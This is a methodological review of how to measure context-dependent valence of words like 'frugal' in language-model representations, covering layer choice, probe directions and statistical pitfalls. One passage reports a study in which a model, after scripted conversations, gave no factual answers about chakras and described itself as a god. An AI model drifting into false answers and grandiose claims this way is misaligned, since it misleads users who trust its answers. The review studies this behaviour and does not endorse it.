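A better analysis would compare each word with itself in different contexts. VAST already includes the material for this, since "murder" appears after both "very pleasant" and "very unpleasant". A researcher could subtract one score from the other to get each word's shift, then test whether thick terms shift more than other words with similar ratings. The subtraction should use projection scores rather than VAST scores. If a context halved all the differences between a word's cosines with the seed words, the numerator and denominator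 of the VAST score would both halve, and the score would stay the same.

### Words with no meaning of their own

If a made-up word takes on the valence of its sentence, then a similar change in the representation of "frugal" may have nothing to do with frugality. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, tested this with invented English words such as "puyfred". People have weak impressions of such words, and models pick up some of these impressions from the spelling. Waal and Cassani trained a regression to predict the ratings of real words from their stored vectors, before any layer had processed them. When they applied it to 1,500 invented words, its predictions from five language models' vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.33 to 0.41.

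They then wrote 100 sentences ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant, each with a gap at the end. One of the unpleasant ones begins "A nauseating stench from the trashy slaughterhouse" and ends with "created a lot of" and the gap. Putting each of 51 invented words into each gap produced 5,100 sentences. For each one, they applied the same regression to the word's contextual embedding and subtracted the prediction for the word alone. They then tested whether this change depended on the valence of the sentence, the valence of the invented word, or both. A larger F in this table means stronger evidence of an effect, and the asterisks mark effects that were statistically significant:

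| Model | F, sentence's valence | F, invented word's valence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 | 99.2* | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 75.3* | 0.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 26.7* | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | 2.9 | 13.9* |
| English BERT | 1.2 | 0.1 |

In the first three models, pleasant sentences raised the scores of invented words and unpleasant ones lowered them. The valences of the word and the sentence also interacted in all five models, though the interaction was hard to interpret for English BERT. Waal and Cassani conclude that context almost entirely determines how the first three models represent an invented word, while RoBERTa preserves much of the word's own valence.

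The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the results support. Suppose two invented words score 1 and −1 alone. If a pleasant sentence adds 3 to each, they score 4 and 2, so both change by 3 and the difference between them stays the same. If the sentence instead overrides the words and both score 3, they change by 2 and 4, so the change depends on where each word started. We would therefore expect a change that does not depend on the word's own valence if the sentence had shifted all the words equally, but not if it had erased the differences between them. By the same reasoning, RoBERTa's result could mean that context partly overrode the words.

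The size of the changes is another reason for caution. In LLaMA 3.2 they averaged about 18 points, more than twice the width of a nine-point scale. A regression trained on stored vectors evidently does not give usable ratings when applied to that model's final vectors, and changes this large could easily hide a small effect of the invented word. Waal and Cassani checked that stored and final vectors were comparable in BERT. For 66% of about 25,000 words, the stored vector was closer to the word's own final-layer average than to any other word's. But this does not establish that the zero point carries over, even in BERT. The table is decent evidence that sentences raise or lower the ratings of invented words in three models, but it doesn't show whether any of those words became positive or negative.

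An invented word also exaggerates the problem for "frugal". Readers of the slaughterhouse sentence would reasonably guess that "puyfred" is something nasty, since they have nothing else to go on. They know what "frugal" means. Models also seem to represent the valence of unfamiliar words more weakly. Wolfe and Caliskan found that words GPT-2 stores whole had a correlation with human ratings of 0.70 before the first layer, while words it splits into pieces never exceeded 0.46. All the invented words were split. (If a model splits "frugal", the last piece is the natural choice in a decoder, because only that piece can draw on the whole word. In GPT-2, it also worked better than averaging the pieces.)

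Replacing the word with BERT's mask token, as in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, has a similar drawback. A researcher could compare the masked position in the treasurer and host passages to see how much the score changes between them without "frugal". But BERT was trained to predict the missing word. If the host passage makes "stingy" a likely prediction, the masked vector will probably reflect the valence of "stingy" as well as the tone of the sentence.

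In their third experiment, Waal and Cassani found that a word can also influence the representation of its sentence. In GPT-2 and multilingual BERT, an invented word with a negative sound made the representation of a pleasant sentence slightly more negative, much as a real negative word did. For GPT-2, this is partly automatic, because the sentence's representation was an average that included the invented word. Subtracting a whole sentence's sentiment from the score at "frugal" would therefore also remove some of the valence of "frugal", so researchers should leave the word out when measuring the tone of its context.

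### Information about the neighbours

Surrounding sentiment is hard to avoid partly because transformers spread information about each word widely across the sentence. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) studied sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" in BERT, ELMo and GPT (an early decoder). They trained classifiers to predict properties of one word from the vector at another, such as whether the subject was singular or plural from the vector at "questioned".

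Using GPT's representation of any token after the subject, even the second "the", classifiers could identify the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. They did no better than chance with tokens before the subject, because a decoder's representation of a token can't include information about later words. The pattern was much the same when Klafka and Ettinger inserted more words into the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The classifiers were less successful at identifying which of 30 nouns was the subject, so a word's general properties seem to spread to other tokens more reliably than its exact identity.

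Klafka and Ettinger did not test valence, but it is another general property and could well spread in the same way. Their results also show that the information in a token's vector need not be about that token's word. The vector at "questioned" contains the information that the lawyer is animate, but this does not mean that the verb is animate. Similarly, the vector at "frugal" could record that the guests are unhappy without representing frugality as bad.

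This would be harmless if a model kept the two kinds of information in separate directions, but it does not seem to do so for sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, learned a sentiment direction from short film reviews with positive or negative adjectives, such as "incredible" and "horrible". They found that models also store sentiment along this direction at commas, full stops and other tokens that have no valence.

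To measure how much this matters, Tigges and colleagues gave the model Pythia-2.8b stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both get invited to a grand gala, and the story ends with one of them feeling "very". The right next word is "excited" for the party lover and "nervous" for the other. They then replaced the information stored at certain tokens with information from a story in which the two people's feelings about parties were swapped, keeping the attention weights fixed. Replacing it at the phrases about parties, but not at the commas after them, weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Replacing it only at the commas weakened that preference by 37%.

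Punctuation also mattered more as distance grew. In a version where full stops followed the phrases, replacing the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing it at the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Ordinary film reviews gave a similar result. Among reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of that loss. These models are small by current standards. More recently, *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation and articles carry a surprising amount of context and that removing them makes models perform worse, though this evidence does not concern sentiment.

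If a comma can have a sentiment score, a token's score does not always measure the sentiment of its word. Putting the emotional words in an earlier sentence does not solve this problem. In "His job is to entertain the guests. He is frugal", the first full stop may hold a summary of how pleasant the situation is, and the model can use that summary when computing the vector for "frugal".

In a decoder, a simple check is to also score the word "is" just before "frugal". Its vector cannot depend on "frugal", which comes later, so any difference between its scores in the two passages must come from the context. If the score falls as far at "is" as at "frugal", the researcher has little reason to attribute the fall to "frugal".

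Some traces, such as the shift that Mickus and colleagues found between first and second sentences in BERT, have nothing to do with sentiment or meaning. That shift was large enough to affect comparisons of meaning. On one benchmark, the similarity of two sentences' vectors correlated with human judgments at 0.59 when BERT processed each sentence separately, but at 0.37 when it processed them as a pair. If most positive seed words were in first sentences and most negative ones in second sentences, the valence direction would partly measure sentence order. Giving BERT each Tweedy passage as a single segment removes this problem.

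### Changes specific to a word

Surrounding sentiment should affect the representations of different words in roughly the same way, so a change that depends on the word is better evidence that the model has adjusted how it represents that word's use.

Tigges and colleagues, for example, looked at 27 negated words in GPT-2, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the sentiment score at the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had learned the direction. The general tone of the context can't easily explain this, since "don't" is not a pleasant word. One part of the network responded specifically to "hesitate" after a negation. So a model can reverse the score at a word because of how the word combines with another. But "doubt" does not itself become a positive word in "Don't doubt it", so the score seems to reflect the whole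 phrase. This is another reason to keep negations out of the test.

Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, studied adjectives without negation. A skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter have different skills, whereas a French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way. If a model reflects this difference, changing the noun should change the vector for "skilled" more than the vector for "French".

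They tested this in four encoders with pairs of sentences that differed only in the noun, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". In all four, the vectors of adjectives like "French" changed least. Next came adjectives like "tall", where the noun sets the standard (a tall five-year-old is not tall for a basketball player). Adjectives like "skilled" and "good" changed more, and those like "alleged", which leave open whether the noun applies at all, changed most. When the sentences differed in the person's name instead, the four groups changed equally, so the differences between groups depended on the noun and not on some adjectives having less stable vectors in general.

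Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained simple probes to predict an adjective's final vector. One used only the adjective's starting vector, and the other used the noun's as well. This table shows how much the noun improved the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors:

| Adjectives | Sentence-transformer | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like "French" | 0.045 | 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
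| Like "tall" | 0.060 | 0.017 | 0.002 | −0.005 |
| Like "skilled" | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| Like "alleged" | 0.113 | 0.025 | 0.015 | −0.007 |

The pattern is clear in the sentence-transformer, a model trained to match paraphrases, but small in BERT and absent in RoBERTa-large. Only the sentence-transformer still showed it when Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the nouns with artificial vectors that resembled nouns but matched no real word. So it is fairly well established that the amount of change depends on the adjective, but less clear that most models compute the change by a general rule.

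This is encouraging for a test of thick terms, because the same noun affected different adjectives differently. If context only added its tone to every word, "French" and "skilled" should have changed by about the same amount. But the study measured how much the vectors changed, not whether they moved towards the positive or negative end of a valence direction. "Skilled" presumably remains praise for both the surgeon and the carpenter. Goodale and Mascarenhas also put "kind" and "cruel" in the same group as "tall", on the view that the noun affects only how much kindness or cruelty is needed for the word to apply. They did not consider whether the noun could also switch the word between praise and criticism.

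They expect decoders to behave differently. Repeating the study with a decoder would require sentences that put the noun first, such as "The surgeon is skilled".

### When the context is also the cause

Removing all influence of context would also remove contextual valence. "Frugal" is a criticism of Tweedy only because we know from the passage that his job is to entertain, so a method that removed everything the passage contributed would remove the criticism too.

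We can see the problem by dividing the score of word w in context c into three parts:

s(w, c) = α_w + β_c + γ_wc

Here α_w is the word's usual valence, β_c is what the context adds to any word in that position, and γ_wc is the adjustment specific to this word in this context. Surrounding sentiment belongs to β. When "frugal" moves from the treasurer's passage, T, to the host's, H, α cancels and the shift is:

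(β_H − β_T) + (γ_H − γ_T)

In the running example, the shift is −4. If the host's passage lowers every word's score by 4, the adjustment specific to "frugal" is zero. If it lowers every score by 1, the adjustment is −3. If it raises every score by 1, perhaps because "entertain" and "guests" are pleasant words, the adjustment is −5. Removing all influence of context would set both β and γ to zero, so "frugal" would have the same score, α, everywhere, and the test could never detect a flip.

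We should remove β and keep γ. The complete test includes control words so that we can estimate β from their scores in the same passages. The choice of control words affects the result. "Thrifty" would probably become a criticism of Tweedy for the same reason as "frugal", so subtracting its shift would remove much of the effect we want to measure.

Statistically adjusting for the sentence's tone can go wrong in the same way. People tend to criticise in unpleasant sentences and praise in pleasant ones. Suppose the valence of "frugal" correlates at 0.9 with the tone of the rest of the sentence across natural examples. Tone accounts for 81% of the variation in valence (0.9² = 0.81), so adjusting for it leaves only 19%. A researcher might conclude that the word's valence hardly varies, although readers may hear clear praise in some sentences and clear criticism in others.

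It is better to write sentences in which tone and evaluation vary separately. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) follows a similar principle for whole texts: it compares positive and negative texts about the same event, so that differences between events can't explain the result. For "frugal", a researcher could begin each Tweedy passage with either "It is a glorious spring" or "It is a miserable winter", and leave the rest unchanged. The scores might be:

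| Opening | Job: balance the accounts | Job: entertain the guests |
|---|---|---|
| Glorious spring | 4 | 0 |
| Miserable winter | 2 | −2 |

In these invented results, the gloomy winter opening lowers the score for "frugal" by 2 whichever job Tweedy has, and changing the job from treasurer to host lowers it by 4 in either season. The weather therefore can't explain the effect of the job. The most informative comparison is between the treasurer in winter, where "frugal" scores 2, and the host in spring, where it scores 0. The word scores lower in the passage with the happier opening, the opposite of what the opening's tone would produce.

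This design does not control for the tone of words like "accounts" and "guests", which change along with the job. Here the pleasant tone of "guests" works against the expected fall, but in other pairs the tone may push towards the expected result. If Tweedy's second job were to comfort the dying, "frugal" could score lower simply because "dying" is a bleak word.

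## Which layer to read

Each Tweedy passage gives a projection score for "frugal" at every layer. The scores can conflict, so a researcher has to decide which to use. In the broadest comparison of layers, *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested how well they could read 58 word properties from each layer of ten models.

### Where a word's usual valence is readable

Five of the models were encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, and five were decoders, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The properties included valence, concreteness, frequency and the age at which people learn a word. Most of the data came from human ratings or from tasks such as deciding quickly whether a string of letters is a word. Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vectors in three ways:

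- Isolated: the word alone.
- Template: the word at the end of "What is the meaning of the word ___?"
- Averaged: the average of the word's vectors in 50 randomly chosen sentences.

At each layer they fitted a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and tested it on words left out of the fitting. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in a property that the regression predicts. Some of that success might come from general features of the vectors, so they repeated the procedure with the ratings shuffled among the words and subtracted the result:

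R²_sel = R²_real − R²_shuffled

Selectivity is the R² of the regression fitted to the real ratings minus the R² of one fitted to shuffled ratings. The shuffled regression predicts ratings for new words worse than guessing the average does, so its R² is negative (here between −0.58 and −0.01). Selectivity is therefore larger than the real R² and is not a share of variation. For example, if the real R² is 0.55 and the shuffled one is −0.15, selectivity is 0.70.

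Putting words in context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and made all 58 properties easier to read. Averaging over 50 sentences worked best, and the template worked almost as well.

The final layer did not have the highest selectivity for any property in any model. In the decoders, under 1% of the best layers fell in the last fifth of the network. In the encoders, 7.4% did when measured by selectivity, but 29.7% did when measured by plain R², which is more than the 20% expected if the best layers were spread evenly. This is strong evidence against reading the last layers of a decoder, but for encoders the answer depends partly on the shuffled baseline.

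Frequency and similar properties tended to be most readable early in the network, and valence and other affective properties later. To compare them, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of mass for each property:

COM = Σ (ℓ/L) d_ℓ / Σ d_ℓ

Here L is the number of layers, and d_ℓ is selectivity at layer ℓ minus its minimum across layers. In an invented model with four layers and d values of 0, 1, 3 and 2, the centre is (0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 + 1 × 2)/6 ≈ 0.79, or about 79% of the way through the model. The centre is steadier than the single best layer, whose selectivity may be only slightly higher than that of other layers. But if a property is readable in both early and late layers, the centre may fall in the middle layers, where the property is hard to read.

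The extraction method also affected the results, about as much as the choice of model did. Selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers for isolated words. For words in context, it stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak over much of the network. The best layer for isolated words is therefore a poor guide to which layer to read for words in sentences.

### Where contextual valence is readable

The ratings in this study are all for words on their own, outside any sentence. The layer that predicts them best is therefore the one where the usual valence of "frugal" is easiest to read. We may need a different layer to read its valence in a particular passage, such as one about a frugal host. Averaging over 50 sentences makes the difference larger because it removes much of what is specific to each sentence.

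Suppose two layers gave these results:

| Layer | Correlation with ratings of isolated words | "Frugal" for the treasurer | "Frugal" for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 1.4 | −0.9 |

A researcher who chose the layer with the highest correlation would read layer 12 and report that the word's valence had hardly changed. If human raters hear criticism in the host's passage, layer 24 is the better choice despite its lower correlation.

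We can't choose a layer just because context has the most influence there. Part of that influence may come from the sentiment of the surrounding words, as it probably did in the later layers of GPT-2 that Wolfe and Caliskan tested.

### How valence changes with depth in different models

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic described vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They read the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network and found that the arrangement of the emotions was stable across the middle and late layers. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers.

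Hollowell had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged Gemma's vectors over the tokens of each story, starting from the fiftieth. Subtracting the average for all the emotions gave one vector per emotion. Hollowell also removed the directions that dominated emotionally neutral dialogues. At each layer, Hollowell then found the first principal component, the direction along which the 171 vectors varied most, and correlated positions along it with human valence ratings for 45 of the emotions:

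| Layers | Average correlation with valence ratings |
|---|---|
| Stored vectors, before any layer | 0.479 |
| 0–11 | 0.465 |
| 12–21 | 0.476 |
| 22–26 | 0.685 |
| 27–34 | 0.735 |
| 35–40 | 0.735 |
| 41–45 | 0.648 |

The first 22 layers did no better than the stored vectors, which do not depend on the sentence. So a correlation of about 0.48 is not evidence that a layer represents anything about how the word is used in a particular sentence.

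The depth profile was very different in Gemma-4-E4B, a newer model from the same developer. With one set of stories, van der Ben and colleagues found that the correlation reached 0.79 within the first 16 layers and had fallen close to zero by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, the correlation stayed near zero until about layer 17 and passed 0.60 by layer 21.

Gemma-4-E4B may have kept the information about valence despite the sudden fall. Like Hollowell, van der Ben and colleagues looked for valence along the direction of greatest variation. Suppose valence has a variance of 4 at one layer and some other property has a variance of 3. If the two figures swap at the next layer, the direction of greatest variation will follow the other property, even though valence is still there. The emotions kept much the same arrangement across Gemma's layers, and van der Ben and colleagues concluded that the model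 had preserved the information. A direction learned from positive and negative examples would compare the layers more fairly, because it is fitted to valence whether or not valence varies most.

Training after the base model can also affect which layer to read, so a layer chosen for one version of a model may be a bad choice for another. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) found that the correlation with valence fell by 0.24 between layers 43 and 45 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, but did not fall in the instruction-tuned version.

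The best layer may also depend on which token a researcher reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) located emotion mainly in the middle layers of several models, but its probes read the last token of each text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal grew stronger from earlier to later tokens. In the replication, Hollowell searched ordinary documents for the tokens that scored highest on each emotion vector. The emotion's own word appeared in 148 of the top-scoring documents but was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them. A direction learned by averaging over stories may therefore find emotional passages well but work poorly at a single word. For "frugal", a researcher should learn the direction from vectors at single words and compare layers at the same position.

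The last layers of a decoder help predict the next token, so the vector at "frugal" may increasingly reflect the model's prediction of the text that follows. After "His job is to entertain the guests. He is frugal", that text might be a complaint about the dinners. A negative score near the end of the network could then measure the predicted complaint more than the valence of "frugal". This is an inference from how decoders work, but it is another reason to prefer earlier layers if they also show the change.

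### Does negative valence come first?

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that good and bad news had their greatest influence at different depths in three small decoders. A typical test used three versions of a sentence, in which the speaker has just been accepted into a PhD programme, been rejected, or received an email about it. Venkatesh ran the model on the neutral version, replaced vectors at one layer with those from the good or bad version, and measured how this changed the next-word probabilities of words like "congratulations" relative to those of words like "sorry". Good news had its largest effect between 53% and 66% of the way through the network, and bad news between 14% and 27%.

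The paper's definition of the largest effect can be read in two ways, and the result for bad news depends on which one was used. Bad news should lower the score, so the most influential layer is the one where the score falls furthest. If the calculation instead picked the highest signed value, it would have selected a layer where bad news barely lowered the score or even raised it.

Hollowell found nearly the opposite order with a different method, which projected each emotion vector onto the model's vocabulary and checked how highly the emotion's own word ranked. In the four smaller Gemma 2 models, positive words ranked higher after the first layer. By the last layer, negative words ranked higher in all six models. Both studies could be right, because one measures influence on the next word and the other measures how easily we can read an emotion from a vector. But together they don't support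 a general rule that negative valence comes first.

Even if Venkatesh's result holds, it may not apply to "frugal". "Rejected" is negative in almost any sentence, and Venkatesh suggests that early layers may recognise such words without much context. "Frugal" is a criticism of Tweedy only because of his job, so the model has to combine the word with information from an earlier sentence.

The scores for a term's praising and critical uses also have to come from the same layer or the same set of layers. Each layer has its own valence direction, zero point and scale, so the treasurer's score at layer 25 is not comparable to the host's score at layer 8.

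### How a search over layers creates false flips

A researcher who looks at every layer and reports the one with the largest flip will usually exaggerate the effect. Suppose that there is no flip, and that a test at any single layer has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The chance that at least one of k independent tests does so is:

1 − 0.95^k

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false flip |
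|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |

For a model with 40 layers, 87% overstates the chance of a false flip because the layers are not independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share most of their information and probably most of their errors. Hollowell found that the arrangement of the emotions in Gemma 2 27B was almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34. The real chance is therefore between 5% and 87%. For the same reason, a flip at eight neighbouring layers is much weaker evidence than a flip in eight independent tests.

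The search also exaggerates the size of the change. Suppose the host's true score is 0.5 at every layer, on a common scale, but quirks of the wording and seed words add errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. With 40 independent errors, the lowest score averages about 2.16 standard deviations below the true one, or 0.5 − 2.16 × 0.8 ≈ −1.2. If the layers are correlated enough to behave like only five independent ones, the lowest score still averages 0.5 − 1.16 × 0.8 ≈ −0.4, so in both cases the search makes a mildly positive word look negative.

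Differences in scale also make it harder to choose a layer. In Gemma 2 27B, the average vector length grew from about 3,300 at layer 12 to 19,400 at layer 31. A shift of the same fraction of the vector's length would therefore be nearly six times as large at layer 31, so a search for the largest raw shift will favour later layers. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of ordinary words' scores at that layer makes the layers easier to compare.

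The choice of layer can determine a result, even when it is made in good faith. Hollowell planned to read each model two-thirds of the way through, which is layer 17.33 in the smallest one, and rounded to 17. In the base version of that model, the correlation with arousal, or emotional intensity, was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. Using layer 18 would have removed nearly all of the apparent increase in this correlation from the smallest base model to the largest.

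When a study searches for the best layer, we can take its score at face value only if the search and the final score used different examples. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), for example, reports that a valence direction in Qwen3-8B scored 0.787, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, after a search selected block 31.

### Choosing the layer with other words

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer with other words and other passages before scoring "frugal" at all. A researcher could use "talkative" for a tour guide and a librarian, or "strict" for a safety inspector and a babysitter, and collect human ratings of each word in both contexts. For each word w, let Δr_w be the change in the average human rating and Δs_ℓw the change in the projection score at layer ℓ. The best layer is the one where the two changes correlate most strongly across words:

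ℓ* = the layer ℓ with the highest corr(Δs_ℓw, Δr_w)

This compares each word with itself, so encoding that "kind" is usually more positive than "cruel" doesn't raise a layer's score. The passages should also vary tone and evaluation separately, as in the version with Tweedy's glorious spring and miserable winter. Otherwise the highest-scoring layer may be the one that picks up the most sentiment from the surrounding text. These examples should exclude "thrifty" and other close relatives of "frugal", as should the examples used to learn the direction.

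With only a few words, the search may well choose a poor layer. That could hide a real flip, but it would not systematically favour a false one, because the scores for "frugal" were not used to choose the layer. If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, I would average their standardised scores. Hollowell proposes something similar for arousal.

If there are too few rated words to choose a layer this way, a researcher can search all the layers and correct for the search. Suppose there are 12 matched pairs of passages, each with one about a frugal treasurer and one about a frugal host. If the job made no difference, swapping the labels "treasurer" and "host" within a pair should not matter. There are 2^12 = 4,096 ways to swap or keep the labels. For each one, the researcher calculates the average shift at every layer, divides it by its standard error and records the most extreme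 value. The result with the real labels is convincing if its most extreme value is more extreme than at least 95% of these. This method accounts for the correlation between layers because every relabelling uses the same vectors. It can test only whether valence shifts, not whether it flips.

Hollowell used a similar check when searching for the depth that best separated the early and late effects of instruction tuning, shuffling the layers 2,000 times and repeating the whole search each time. In the smallest model, only one shuffle produced a separation as large as the real one, and in the two larger models none did.

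Whichever method they use, researchers should publish the scores at every layer as well as the main result. These scores help check the code, because the shift in the stored vectors, before the first layer, must be exactly zero. A flip that appears at one layer but not at its neighbours is probably an accident. One that appears only in the last few layers may reflect the model's prediction of the next word.

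Any average over layers is also worth recalculating with each layer left out in turn. In Hollowell's study, instruction tuning and model size both appeared to affect the stability of the emotion vectors, but both effects came from the final layer of a single model. Without that layer, the effect of instruction tuning disappeared and the effect of model size reversed.

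## Whether the valence direction stays the same across contexts

A researcher learns the valence direction from one set of sentences and uses it to score "frugal" in others. This works only if positive and negative valence still separate along the same direction in the new sentences. Otherwise, "frugal" could get a negative score when it describes the host, even though the model represents its valence the same way as when it describes the treasurer. No study appears to have checked this for a single thick term, but several studies from 2026 tested directions for sentiment, truth and ethics in more than one context.

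### Sentiment in eight styles

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* used GPT-4o to write short texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event had a good and a bad version, and each version was written in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The researchers ran the resulting 3,536 texts (221 × 8 × 2) through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

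The sentiment difference vector for event s in style u is:

Δ_su = h(positive text) − h(negative text)

Here h is either the average of the text's token vectors or the vector of its last token. The shared sentiment direction is the sum of these differences over 155 of the events and all eight styles, scaled to length one:

B = Σ Δ_su / |Σ Δ_su|

The researchers then averaged the difference vectors for 33 events that they had not used to learn B. The median cosine between this average and B was 0.953 to 0.975 (an angle of 13° to 18°), depending on the model and on how they averaged. But for a typical single pair of texts, B accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference vector's squared length, which means the vector was at an angle of 57° to 65° to B.

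Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Suppose four pairs have these differences:

(1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, −2)

Each vector has a squared length of 5, and the first entry contributes 1 of that, or 20%. But their average is (1, 0, 0), which points exactly along the first axis.

Averaging on this scale roughly accounts for the real figures too. If B captures 20% of each pair's squared length and the rest is unrelated from pair to pair, the average of n pairs should have this cosine with B:

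√(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/n))

This gives 0.944 for 33 pairs and 0.985 for 132 pairs (33 events in four styles). The observed cosines fall between these two values.

Even after removing B from the differences, the researchers could identify the tone or audience a difference came from more often than when they shuffled the style labels. So the difference between good and bad news depends partly on how someone tells the news.

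The high cosines don't rule out differences between styles, because each held-out average mixed all four tones or all four audiences, and B came from all eight styles. Suppose the difference pointed along (1, 0.5) in formal texts and (1, −0.5) in casual ones. The average would point along (1, 0) and match B perfectly, although the formal and casual directions were 53° apart. The study therefore gives good evidence that a sentiment direction carries over to new events, but much weaker evidence that it carries over from one style to another. A direct test would be to learn one direction from formal texts alone and compare it with one learned from casual texts.

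The figures for single pairs also show why one pair of Tweedy passages is not enough. If B captures 20% of the difference's squared length, the rest of the difference is twice as long as the part along B. A learned direction that is off by 15° would include some of the rest, so the measured shift could be as little as about 0.45 or as much as about 1.5 times its real size. Averaging over many pairs reduces this error if the irrelevant differences vary from pair to pair.

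All of this concerns whole texts of 15 to 35 words with plainly good or bad outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the direction stays the same at a single word whose valence depends on someone's job.

### Answers that change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, came closer to the test for "frugal" because they read the vector at a single word. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and took the vector at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, using vectors from questions with nothing before them.

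Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's score for answer a to question q, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the factual and non-factual answers. The margin score is:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If "No" scores 4 and "Yes" scores −3 for the question about sound, that question adds 7 to the margin. If a different context changes the scores to −2 and 1, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that, overall, the non-factual answers lie further towards the "factual" end than the factual ones. Adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the margin unchanged, so a uniform shift in the scores can't reverse its sign.

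In the first experiment, the user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. Two examples of reversed answers followed. On questions not used for training, the instruction greatly reduced the margin, and after the examples it was negative. A direction for ethics, learned from questions about right and wrong, reversed in the same way. Qwen3 14B showed both reversals too, though less cleanly.

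Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their "factuality" direction really tracked which answer the model ought to give. That answer is normally true, but not on opposite day. They relearned the direction with opposite-day examples in the training set, so that it had to identify factual answers both on opposite day and otherwise.

They tested the new direction on two conversations written in advance. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers followed the same pattern:

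| Questions | What came before | Factual answers given | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Nothing | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Negative (first direction) |
| General facts | Either conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Nothing | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | Nothing | 77.8% | Positive |
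| Chakras | Chakras conversation | 0% | Negative |

Choosing another layer would not have avoided the reversals. The direction couldn't reliably separate even general facts until around layers 24 to 26, and the reversals were already present at that point and remained fairly consistent through the later layers. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

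The researchers favor role-play as the explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

But role-play does not always change a truth score this much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin. It scored false statements that those people would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Training the model to answer in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Instructing it to play the character also changed what it said far more than how it represented truth.

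The two studies may differ because a statement about the aether is a complete claim, whereas "Yes" has no content without its question. The vector at "Yes" may therefore depend more on what the conversation makes appropriate. "Frugal" falls in between, since it has a meaning of its own but gets at least some of its valence from Tweedy's job. Neither study shows how stable the valence direction for "frugal" will be.

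Experiments that change a model's vectors also show that a direction's effect can depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues learned a direction that, when added to the vectors just before an answer, made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made "Yes" less likely for questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation its effect was much the same as before. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models and found that adding a concept's direction could suppress the concept in some contexts. These experiments measure how a direction affects the model's next words, so they are only indirect evidence about what a projection score means.

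### A valence axis from nine emotions

Two related papers, *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* and *Nine Emotion Centroids*, raise the further worry that many directions may separate positive from negative equally well. Both find a valence axis without labelling any text as positive or negative. They instead use nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and neutral.

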